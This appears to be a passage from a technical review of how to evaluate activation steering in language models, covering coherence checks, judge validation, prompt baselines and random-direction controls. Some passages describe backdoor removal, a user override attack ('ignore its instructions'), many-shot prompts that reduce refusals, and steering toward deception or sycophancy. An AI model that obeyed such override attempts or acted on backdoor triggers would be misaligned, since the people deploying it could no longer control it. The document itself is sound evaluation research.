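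The vectors that changed choices have a problem much like the letter problem. In both tasks the riskier choice is also the larger number, so it is hard to tell whether a vector increases risk-taking or just makes the model give bigger numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface cues of this kind from their vectors. Afterwards, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while the own-choice vectors kept 74%. But the own-choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the team moved them from one task to the other.

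The team could also make the two outcomes diverge by adding a vector for choices and subtracting one for self-report. Reported and chosen risk then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. All of these outcomes are option probabilities from single decisions, so we don't know how the vectors would affect a model that plays a game with many decisions or explains its choices in writing. The results are still good evidence that a questionnaire cannot replace a behavioural test.

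### Coherence and general ability

A strong enough vector damages the model, and an evaluation can count the damaged output as a success. For example, the rule that Turner and colleagues used for their wedding vector would count a completion that repeats "wedding" forty times. Evaluations therefore need to check coherence (how fluent and relevant the steered text remains) and abilities that the vector was not meant to change.

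Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives an early example of a usable range of strengths. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range is specific to this model and this way of scaling features, but a similar sweep can find the usable range for another model.

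Even at steering strengths that preserved the model's abilities, features affected answers on subjects other than their own. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by 3.9%. Anthropic found these effects because it ran every evaluation on every feature, including pairs with no obvious connection.

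Both ability tests were multiple-choice, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledged. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that such benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They were trying to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Multiple-choice tests may miss the damage because each answer takes one token, while small errors in a long answer can build up into loops or nonsense.

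The coherence check should therefore use the same written answers as the behaviour score. Separate averages can't show how many answers are both readable and show the behaviour. If 80 of 100 answers show the behaviour and 70 are readable, anywhere from 50 to 70 could do both. A success should require both in the same answer, as it did for Ye and colleagues. Comparisons between steering and prompts are fair only when both methods leave the text equally readable.

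A finding of "no significant drop" is weak evidence that general ability was preserved. With two independent sets of 500 questions and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so a real loss of three points would often go undetected. Running both models on the same questions usually reduces this error. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance (a non-inferiority margin) and require the whole confidence interval for the loss to stay below it.

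### Checking the judge against people

LLM judges make large free-text tests affordable, but their scores need checking on steered outputs, because a judge that scores ordinary answers accurately may score repetitive or oddly confident ones incorrectly.

Gao and colleagues provide a good example of this check. Their three judges, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored 918 answers on a fixed scale, and the team used the median score for each answer. For the human check, the team drew 180 answers covering both models, all three behaviours, and negative, zero and positive strengths. Two people scored them in different random orders without seeing the model, the strength or the judges' scores. A third person, blinded in the same way, settled the 17 cases in which the two differed by three points or more.

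The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores, and 82% were within one point of them. The two people agreed with each other about as well (also 0.93 and 82%), which is roughly the best agreement one could expect from a judge. Agreement was weaker for refusal, where the rank correlation was 0.65.

A judge's scores can agree closely with human scores and still misstate the effect of steering, which is the difference between steered and unsteered answers. If the judge scored every steered answer one point too high, the correlation with human scores could stay high while the estimated effect was off by one point. The average effects in this study were only 1.60 points for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy. The team therefore also compared human and automatic estimates of the effect across 12 comparisons of steered with unsteered answers. The estimates correlated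 at 0.89 and had the same direction in 10 of them.

Judges also use the scale differently. Claude gave all eleven possible scores, while Gemini mostly gave the values described in the instructions. Claude's estimate of the hallucination effect was 1.45, and Gemini's was 1.84. Every condition in a study should therefore have the same judges and instructions. The experimenter should also decide how much agreement is enough before seeing the scores, because a judge can fail, as the one in *SteerCheck* did, and it is tempting to relax the standard afterwards.

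## Comparing steering with prompts

Papers use "prompt control" for several different runs, each suited to a different question. All of them should use the same sampling settings and scoring as the steered run.

| Run | What the model receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned instruction | A request for the behaviour, chosen on the selection questions | Could words have done as well? |
| Source prompts | The text that supplied the vector's activations | Does the vector add anything to the text it came from? |
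| Neutral paraphrases | The ordinary prompt in several wordings, with no request for the behaviour | How far does wording alone move the score? |
| Filler | Irrelevant text as long as the instruction | Would any extra text have this effect? |
| Two-by-two | Neither, vector only, prompt only, both | Does the vector still help once the prompt is there? |

A tuned instruction is the most important comparison for someone deciding what to deploy. For a vector meant to shorten a model's reasoning, the instruction would be a request to be concise.

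A tighter comparison uses the prompts that the vector was built from as the control, because the prompt and the vector then carry the same information. If the vector came from instructions, the control gives the model those instructions. If it came from CAA's question-and-answer pairs, the control puts some of the pairs in the prompt as worked examples. The comparison needs results for individual samples as well as averages. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven helped on average and none was clearly best, but the effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended.

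Filler text serves as a control for prompts, much as a random direction does for steering. Comparing a 60-token instruction with 60 tokens about the weather controls for the added context length. If accuracy rises by three points with the instruction and two with the filler, the instruction's content accounts for only about one point.

### How far wording alone moves a score

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, without changing the answer options. They then tested 34 models on the original and all five paraphrases of each question. Depending on the benchmark, the average model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions. Scores were mostly lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did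 worse than on the original wording, five did about the same and one did better. But the models' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark.

The stable ranking suggests that a new wording shifts most models in the same direction. If it also shifts the steered and unsteered versions of one model equally, the shift cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. Running every wording with and without the vector tests this. Here are some invented scores:

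| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 61 | 64 | 58 | 63 | 60 | 61.2 |
| Steered | 64 | 65 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 63.6 |

Steering raises the score under all five prompt wordings, so wording doesn't explain the average gain of 2.4 points. However, the best unsteered wording scores 64, slightly above the steered average. If that wording kept its lead on new questions, rewriting the prompt would have worked as well as adding the vector.

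The wording of the answers matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found gaps of more than six points after rephrasing only the correct answers. To correct for this, it paraphrases every option and scores each by its most probable version.

Some of this sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less between templates when an LLM judged the answers than when they were scored by log-likelihood or rigid answer matching. Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable token as the answer, so their figures may overstate how much a written answer would change. A steering study should measure sensitivity to wording with the same outcome measure it uses to evaluate the steering vector.

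### AxBench: prompts first, by a wide margin

*AxBench* provides most of the standard results comparing prompts with steering vectors. The task is to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. The concepts come from automatically written labels for sparse-autoencoder features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the methods learn from 72 answers that contain it and 72 that don't.

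The steered model then answers ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five supply the score. An LLM judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Marks of 2, 2 and 0 give zero, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent answer full of the concept therefore earns nothing if it ignores the instruction. Averaged over the four layers, the main results were:

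| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations at several layers) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The mean-difference vector, which is close to CAA but uses unpaired examples, scored about a quarter of what the prompt did. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but fell well short at the better layer of the larger model (0.630 against 1.075).

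Vectors did much better at detecting whether a text contains a concept than at steering. A linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, where it scored 0.098. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore work poorly for steering.

The prompt won with little tuning. A language model wrote one instruction per concept, with no selection among alternatives, while each vector's strength was chosen from 14 values. The task may favour prompts, though, because many of the labels describe particular words or tokens, and words are the easiest thing to request in a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency, so a method could damage arithmetic or safety behaviour without lowering its score.

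### Vectors that catch up

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, a method that changes how the vector is trained. Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary answer and an answer containing the concept. Training makes the concept answer more probable relative to the ordinary one when the vector is added to the activations, and less probable when the vector's direction is projected out of them.

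Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained the intervention to imitate a prompt. Since a prompt's effect on activations varies from token to token, they let the strength vary too:

h′ = h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w and b are learned parameters that set the strength of the push based on the activation h. If w·h + b is −0.5 at one token and 2 at the next, the first gets no push and the second gets twice α·v. Training uses answers that the model wrote under an instruction, and adjusts v, w and b to make the steered activations match the ones the instruction produced. On two of their three benchmarks, the team first removed answers that didn't show the behaviour or read badly. Steering on those benchmarks is therefore trained only on the prompt's successes, which is one way it could outperform the prompt.

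Both teams used AxBench's data and scoring. At layer 20 of each Gemma-2 model, the scores were:

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Prompt imitation at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS closed about 44% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt in the 2B model and about 59% in the 9B model. It still scored below the prompt in the newer Gemma-3 models, with 1.230 against 1.486 at 12 billion parameters and 1.269 against 1.547 at 27 billion. Prompt imitation scored higher than the prompt, but it intervenes at every layer, which is a much larger edit than one vector. Its answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction in the 2B model.

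### Why equal coherence matters

AxBench folds fluency into the score. Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas hold coherence fixed instead. For each vector, they searched for strengths that gave coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolated the behaviour score between them. This table gives the behaviour score out of 100, first at the coherence that the prompted model reached and then, for comparison, at a coherence of 80:

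| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector, prompt's coherence | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt imitation at all layers, prompt's coherence | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Mean-difference vector, coherence 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |

On Qwen, the prompt scores 71.6 and the mean-difference vector scores 34.8 at the same coherence, so the prompt is ahead by about 37 points. If the coherence of the steered text is allowed to fall to 80, the vector scores 74.8. A study that didn't match coherence would therefore have reported a small win for the vector.

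Prompt imitation matches the prompt on both Llama models and beats it on Qwen. A constant-strength vector at every layer, trained on the same goal, did nearly as well (95.8, 91.3 and 83.6). Most of the improvement over the mean-difference vector may therefore come from training to imitate the prompt and from using all the layers, and little from varying the strength token by token.

### A newer vector against a weak prompt

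In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues reported good results from a single vector, without training. They start from the concept's mean activation minus the average of all concepts' means. They then keep only the part that lies along directions in which the concept's own examples vary a lot and other concepts' examples vary little. They do this to discard topic and style that got into the examples by accident.

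The results split by type of task:

| Task | Model | No steering | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| AxBench (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 58.7 | 80.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Big Five personality traits | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| Big Five personality traits | Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
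| Basic emotions | Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

Prompts still do better on AxBench's topics, but the vector does better on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The vector's advantage deserves less weight because the team tuned its strength and two other settings for every concept by cross-validation, but used one short template for the prompt. On Gemma, this template made TruthfulQA scores worse than using no prompt, so anyone tuning the prompt would have dropped it. A human study with 23 raters confirmed the judge's ranking of the steering methods but did not include prompting.

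As of late 2026, vectors can match or beat the available prompts on personality, emotion and persona tasks, and prompt imitation can also do this on AxBench's topics. Prompts still beat simple one-layer vectors on topics. No study here tunes the prompt as much as the vector, so we don't know how many of the vectors' leads would remain if both were tuned equally.

### Prompt and vector together

A vector that loses to a prompt can still be worth adding to it. The two-by-two design tests this with four runs, and its result is the interaction:

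interaction = (both − prompt only) − (vector only − neither)

An interaction of zero means that the vector adds the same amount with or without the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, include all four runs. A script checks whether an answer obeys a format rule, such as having a set number of sections, and the "neither" run leaves the rule out of the prompt. Two of their single-layer methods gave these percentages of compliant answers:

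| Model and strength | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, strength varies by token | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | −47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, constant strength | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 | +7.3 |

Both interventions raise the score with the prompt by 7.4 points, but their interactions with the prompt have opposite signs. The vector on the 9B model adds 54.7 points without the prompt, so most of its effect overlaps with the prompt's. Some of this negative interaction is unavoidable, because the prompt alone scores 85.7 and the maximum is 100. Log odds have no ceiling, and on that scale the vector adds 0.8 with the prompt, compared with 2.7 alone, so the ceiling does not fully explain the overlap.

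The constant vector on the 2B model has almost no effect on its own. An experimenter who tested only the "vector" and "neither" conditions would have discarded it. Perhaps it strengthens a rule already in the prompt but can't introduce one.

Adding the token-varying vector to the prompt lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 on Mistral-7B but barely changed it on Gemma-2-9B (94.8 to 94.6). Prompting beat the all-layer version of that method, which was trained to make compliant answers more probable, on three of the four models tested. Five of the 12 rule types take an argument, such as the number of sections, which one fixed vector cannot specify. When those five were excluded, the all-layer version beat prompting on three of the four models.

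### Traits and knowledge

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) asked which behaviours suit steering. They compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 evaluation prompts for each behaviour. Each steering vector, applied at layer 15, was the mean difference in activations between answers to prompts that elicit the behaviour and answers to prompts that elicit its opposite or something neutral. The prompt control began with "You are" and a description, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored how well each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

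| Category | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak attribute the split to the difference between dispositions and propositions. A trait changes how a model talks about any subject, and a single direction in the activations may capture that change. Sounding like Marie Curie also requires facts about her life and work. In their account, a vector can shift the style but can't bring up facts that aren't already active in the context, whereas her name in a prompt brings them up immediately.

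This explanation is plausible and fits Xenos and colleagues' results, where the vector did better on traits and the prompt did better on topics. But Bas and Novak did not test it directly. A two-by-two design could do so by varying whether the vector is applied and whether the prompt includes a short biography, without ever asking the model to play the part. If the vector works once the biography is added, missing facts were the problem. If it still fails, the vector or the choice of layer may be at fault, since the study tested only one layer.

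The narrow wins on traits and misaligned behaviour are also doubtful, because steering badly damaged the text. Across all trials, average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and average relevance to the question was 44.0 and roughly 80. These averages may include steering strengths well beyond the best one, so they don't show how readable the winning answers were. Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that readability matters to the comparison. With the same kind of vector on the same model, for three misaligned personas, steering scored 30.2 and prompting 95.7 at equal coherence.

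The "You are" template is also a poor way to request some behaviours. Steering beat it by more than 60 points on hallucination, a gap due as much to the weak prompt as to the steering vector.

### States that no prompt produces

Suppose a vector beats every prompt that an experimenter tries. The search for prompts may have been too small. Another possibility is that steering puts the model in a state no prompt can reach. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this. (A mapping is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Here it runs from prompts to activations.) In outline:

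1. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. The reachable activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space.
2. Take one steered prompt and one ordinary prompt. The squared distance between their activations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero.
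3. The authors construct weights for which the distance is not zero. An exact match between these two prompts therefore has probability zero when the weights start from a random draw, and ordinary training preserves this.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

The proof covers random vectors and mean-difference vectors. It also covers a vector chosen so that the steered activation exactly matches a reachable one at one token, because the activations then differ at the next token.

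Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. It found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. When the team instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers.

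Their other search used prompts with up to 64 examples of the model complying with requests it would normally refuse. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B refused less, much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from its steered activations than they were with no examples.

This last result limits what we can conclude from the theorem when comparing steering with prompts. The theorem rules out identical activations, but many different activations lead to the same text. In exact arithmetic, it would apply equally to a vector a billionth as long, which would change no answers. The practical question is how close a prompt can get, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

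For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found some evidence that only some steering methods produce activations close to those a prompt produces. From layer 10 onwards, prompt imitation at all layers came closer to the prompted activations than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. Ordinary one-layer vectors left the activations at the steered layer further from the prompted ones than they were without steering.

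A prompt that matches a vector's score therefore shows that steering wasn't needed to reach that score, but not that the prompt and the vector work in the same way. If a prompt falls short, the search may have been poor or prompting may have a real limit, and we can't determine which from the theorem. The theorem is still a reason not to treat behaviour under steering as proof that users could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

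### Effort, cost and override

The comparisons in this section mostly gave vectors more tuning than prompts. Wu and colleagues ran 72 training configurations per method on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones, and compared the results with instructions written by a language model. Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 but only one prompt template. Because prompts had less tuning, the results where prompting won are more reliable than those where it lost. When prompts get as many attempts as vectors, one attempt should be an empty prompt, so that an instruction that scores worse than no instruction on the selection questions isn't chosen.

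Computation, like memory, gives little reason to prefer either steering or prompting. To generate one token, a typical 7-billion-parameter model does about 14 billion operations with its weights. Each token already in the context adds about half a million more through attention, so a 400-token instruction adds 0.2 billion, or about 1.5%. *On representation steering* gives a lower figure, 0.24% in a context of 4,096 tokens. A steering vector adds almost no computation per token, but someone has to build it, store it and change the program that runs the model.

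Resistance to user override is a better argument for steering vectors. Wu and colleagues tested suppression, in which the model must avoid a concept. They used AxBench's scoring but reversed the concept score, so that avoiding the concept raised it. In the ordinary test, the user's request invites the concept, while in the override test, the user tells the model to ignore its instructions. The two tests use different concepts, so scores are comparable only within each test.

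| Test | Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Instruction | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Ordinary | RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Override | Instruction before the user's text | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Override | Instruction after the user's text | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Override | RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The instruction suppresses the concept better than the vector until the user attacks it. Under attack, it does worse on the larger model, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's. The vector's advantage depends on the layer and the attack. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the 0.561 of an instruction placed first. When the user filled the context of Gemma-3-12B with examples of rule-breaking, an instruction placed after the user's text was as effective as the vector.

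An instruction can also lose its effect over a long conversation without an attack. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, from 93% to 80% with their vector, and from 36% to 10% with CAA. They did not test repeating the instruction every few turns, which would be the obvious prompt control for a long conversation.

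## Comparing the steering vector with random and reshuffled directions

A prompt control tests whether prompting could produce the same gain, but it does not test whether the gain depends on the steering vector's direction. Almost any vector changes a model's output if its norm is large enough, so the experimenter repeats the evaluation with vectors that point in other directions and checks whether the steering vector does better.

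### Why a large push in any direction matters

Models tolerate small changes to their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's and found that the output barely changed within a region, then changed sharply at a boundary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls this tolerance an activation plateau. A short random vector will therefore often have almost no effect, while a long one can move the activation across a boundary whatever its direction.

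Adding a long vector also weakens the information already in the activation. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. If an activation has length 10 and the experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length 14.1, so rescaling leaves the original content at 71% of its usual strength. With an added vector of length 30, this falls to 32%. If the user's opinion is represented less strongly, the model may agree with it less often, and a random vector would then appear to reduce sycophancy.

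### Five kinds of control vector

The controls below share progressively more with the steering vector. The last one, the exact reverse, shares everything except the sign.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Draw each entry from a normal distribution | Any push of this size works |
| Direction in the main activation subspace | Combine the activations' top principal components with random weights | Any push along the directions where activations vary most works |
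| Sign-randomised direction | Flip the order of each example pair with probability one half, then average the differences | Any vector from these examples works |
| Vector for another concept | Apply the same recipe to an unrelated or competing behaviour | Any vector from this recipe works |
| Exact reverse | Multiply the steering vector by −1 | The sign makes no difference |

Random directions are the easiest controls to beat because they are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a random direction with d entries, the cosine with any fixed vector has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for 5,000 entries. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction mostly shifts them in ways they seldom vary. Controls drawn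 from the main subspace, where activations vary most, avoid this problem.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* includes another useful control, a vector made by subtracting the activations of randomly paired texts. This vector has the form of a contrastive vector, but the paired texts don't differ by a consistent concept.

### Matching by length and by KL divergence

A control vector should disturb the model as much as the steering vector does. The usual method gives both vectors the same length and multiplies them by the same α. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because it reacts strongly to movement in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one test by Gao and colleagues, a component with 15.4% of a vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the vector's effect on answer letters.

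*SteerCheck* matches the disturbance instead. It measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities from p to q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the KL divergence is about 0.1. *SteerCheck* averages this quantity over neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and calls the average κ. For a vector v of length 1 and a small strength c,

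κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose a model represents each token with two numbers, and the sensitivities along those two axes are 4 and 1. At c = 0.2, a push along the first axis gives κ = 0.08, and an equally long push along the second gives κ = 0.02. The second push would have to be twice as long to cause the same disturbance.

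The change in a behaviour score s is then approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. With κ fixed, vectors differ only in how well they line up with that direction, after allowing for sensitivity, and this is what a test of specificity should compare.

These approximations fail for large pushes, so *SteerCheck* measures κ directly. For every vector, it searches for a strength that gives κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens, without using the behaviour scores. The match holds only for the neutral prompts. A vector that acts mainly when its topic comes up will have little effect there, so the search will give it a large strength.

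Plotting KL divergence against vector length for several kinds of direction shows how much the choice of method matters in a given model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) plots this for lengths up to 101, in a layer where two ordinary activations are about 82 apart on average.

### How many control vectors to draw

Suppose the experimenter draws B control vectors and k of them do at least as well as the steering vector. The p-value is

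p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The steering vector is one of the B + 1 candidates, so p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), however large the effect. Adding test questions makes each vector's score more precise but does not change this limit.

Testing several families of control also requires a correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of families, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets a later result fall below an earlier one. With three families, the limits are:

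| Draws per family | Smallest p-value | Smallest after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |

A comparison with three random vectors can't give a p-value below 0.25, even if the steering vector does far better than all of them. Gao and colleagues subtracted five random vectors, which gives a rough estimate of the average effect of doing so, but five are too few to show that the steering vector is unusual.

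*SteerCheck* first drew 100 vectors per family, too few for any corrected p-value to reach its threshold of 0.01. Its main test used 320 per family. Even then, if just one control in each family matched the steering vector, all three corrected p-values would be 0.019, above the threshold.

### What 960 interventions on one model showed

The main test used a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, added at layer 28. The outcome was the model's preference for the target answer over the other, in log odds, averaged over 128 questions. The researchers fixed the vectors, thresholds and tests before looking at the results. Steering raised the preference by 4.23. The 960 controls, 320 from each family, gave the following results at equal KL divergence:

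| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Draws at or above 4.23 | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace (top eight components) | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The steering vector passes the test against the random and subspace controls but narrowly fails against the sign-randomised ones. It did better than 316 of the 320 sign-randomised draws, which would have been enough to pass at the common significance threshold of 0.05.

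Random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. To a first approximation, their effects should average zero, because half of them point slightly towards the target answer and half slightly away. An average this far from zero suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction shifted it towards the target answer. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would not have revealed this.

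*SteerCheck* also required the vector to do well on the questions where it helped least. The seventh-smallest of the 128 effects was −1.50, so steering moved some answers the wrong way. This result was no better than the controls' results in any family, so the vector failed the complete test. However, the researchers don't know how often this part of the test would detect a real effect.

They also checked that it was possible for a vector to pass. With 999 controls per family and 512 questions, a vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held under a conservative check that slightly relaxed the assumptions behind the sign flips.

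### Why reshuffled vectors stay close to the original

A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original steering vector, even though flipping pairs at random should remove the concept. The four that outperformed the original all had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it.

The small example used earlier to build a CAA vector shows the reason. Its three differences were (3, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with mean v = (2, 0). There are eight ways to assign signs to three pairs:

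- Flipping nothing, or only the third pair, gives a vector in exactly the direction of v.
- Flipping only the second gives (4, −2) before averaging, which is 27 degrees from v.
- Flipping only the first gives (0, 2), which is perpendicular to v.
- The other four combinations are the reverses of these.

Randomly flipped differences mostly cancel, so the average of many is short. But matching by length or KL divergence rescales that average to full size, including whatever part of it still lies along the steering vector v.

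*SteerCheck* predicts this alignment from the example pairs alone. Let d_i be the difference for pair i, and u the steering vector scaled to length 1. The diagnostic is

A = √(mean of (d_i · u)²) / √(mean of |d_i|²)

A² is the share of the differences' squared length that lies along the steering vector's direction, u. Randomly flipping the signs of the N pair differences and averaging them gives a vector of length about √(mean of |d_i|²)/√N, whose component along u has a spread of √(mean of (d_i · u)²)/√N. The cosine with the steering vector is the component divided by the length, so √N cancels and the typical cosine is about A. Collecting more pairs therefore does not by itself make the controls more independent of the steering vector. For the Qwen vector, A is 0.606 and the measured spread of the cosines is 0.577. Across 21 combinations of examples and layers in two related Qwen series,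 the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that CAA works more reliably when individual differences point in a similar direction to their mean. These vectors also have a high A, so the best-constructed vectors are the hardest to tell apart from their sign-randomised controls. *SteerCheck* recommends publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

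The 960 controls also show how the effect varies with alignment:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Draws | Effect, as share of the vector's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the original, an angle of about 73 degrees, still had 73% of its effect. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that the experimenter has found *the* sycophancy direction. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results. It pools families of vectors that differ in more than their alignment with the original, and it covers only one behaviour, one layer and one model.

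### Correcting facts or contradicting the user

*SteerCheck* next repeated the procedure on 1,024 new test items from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. Steering raised Qwen's average preference for the correct answer by 0.37, and the reversed vector lowered it by 0.90. The effect didn't replicate in DeepSeek, and steering lowered Gemma-3-27B's preference for the correct answer by 0.13. Accuracy didn't reliably improve in any of the three models.

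The team then used 64 science facts to separate truthfulness from disagreement. Each fact appeared in two prompts, one in which the user asserted something wrong and one in which the user was right. A vector for truthfulness should help with the first prompt and do no harm with the second. The team measured preferences between complete answer choices and between possible continuations, and allowed a loss of at most 0.10 when the user was right:

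| Model | Measure | Score when user is wrong | Change when user is right | Within the allowed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Answer choice | Rises | +3.06 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Continuation | Rises | −0.13 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Answer choice | Rises | −0.29 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Continuation | Rises | −0.13 | No |

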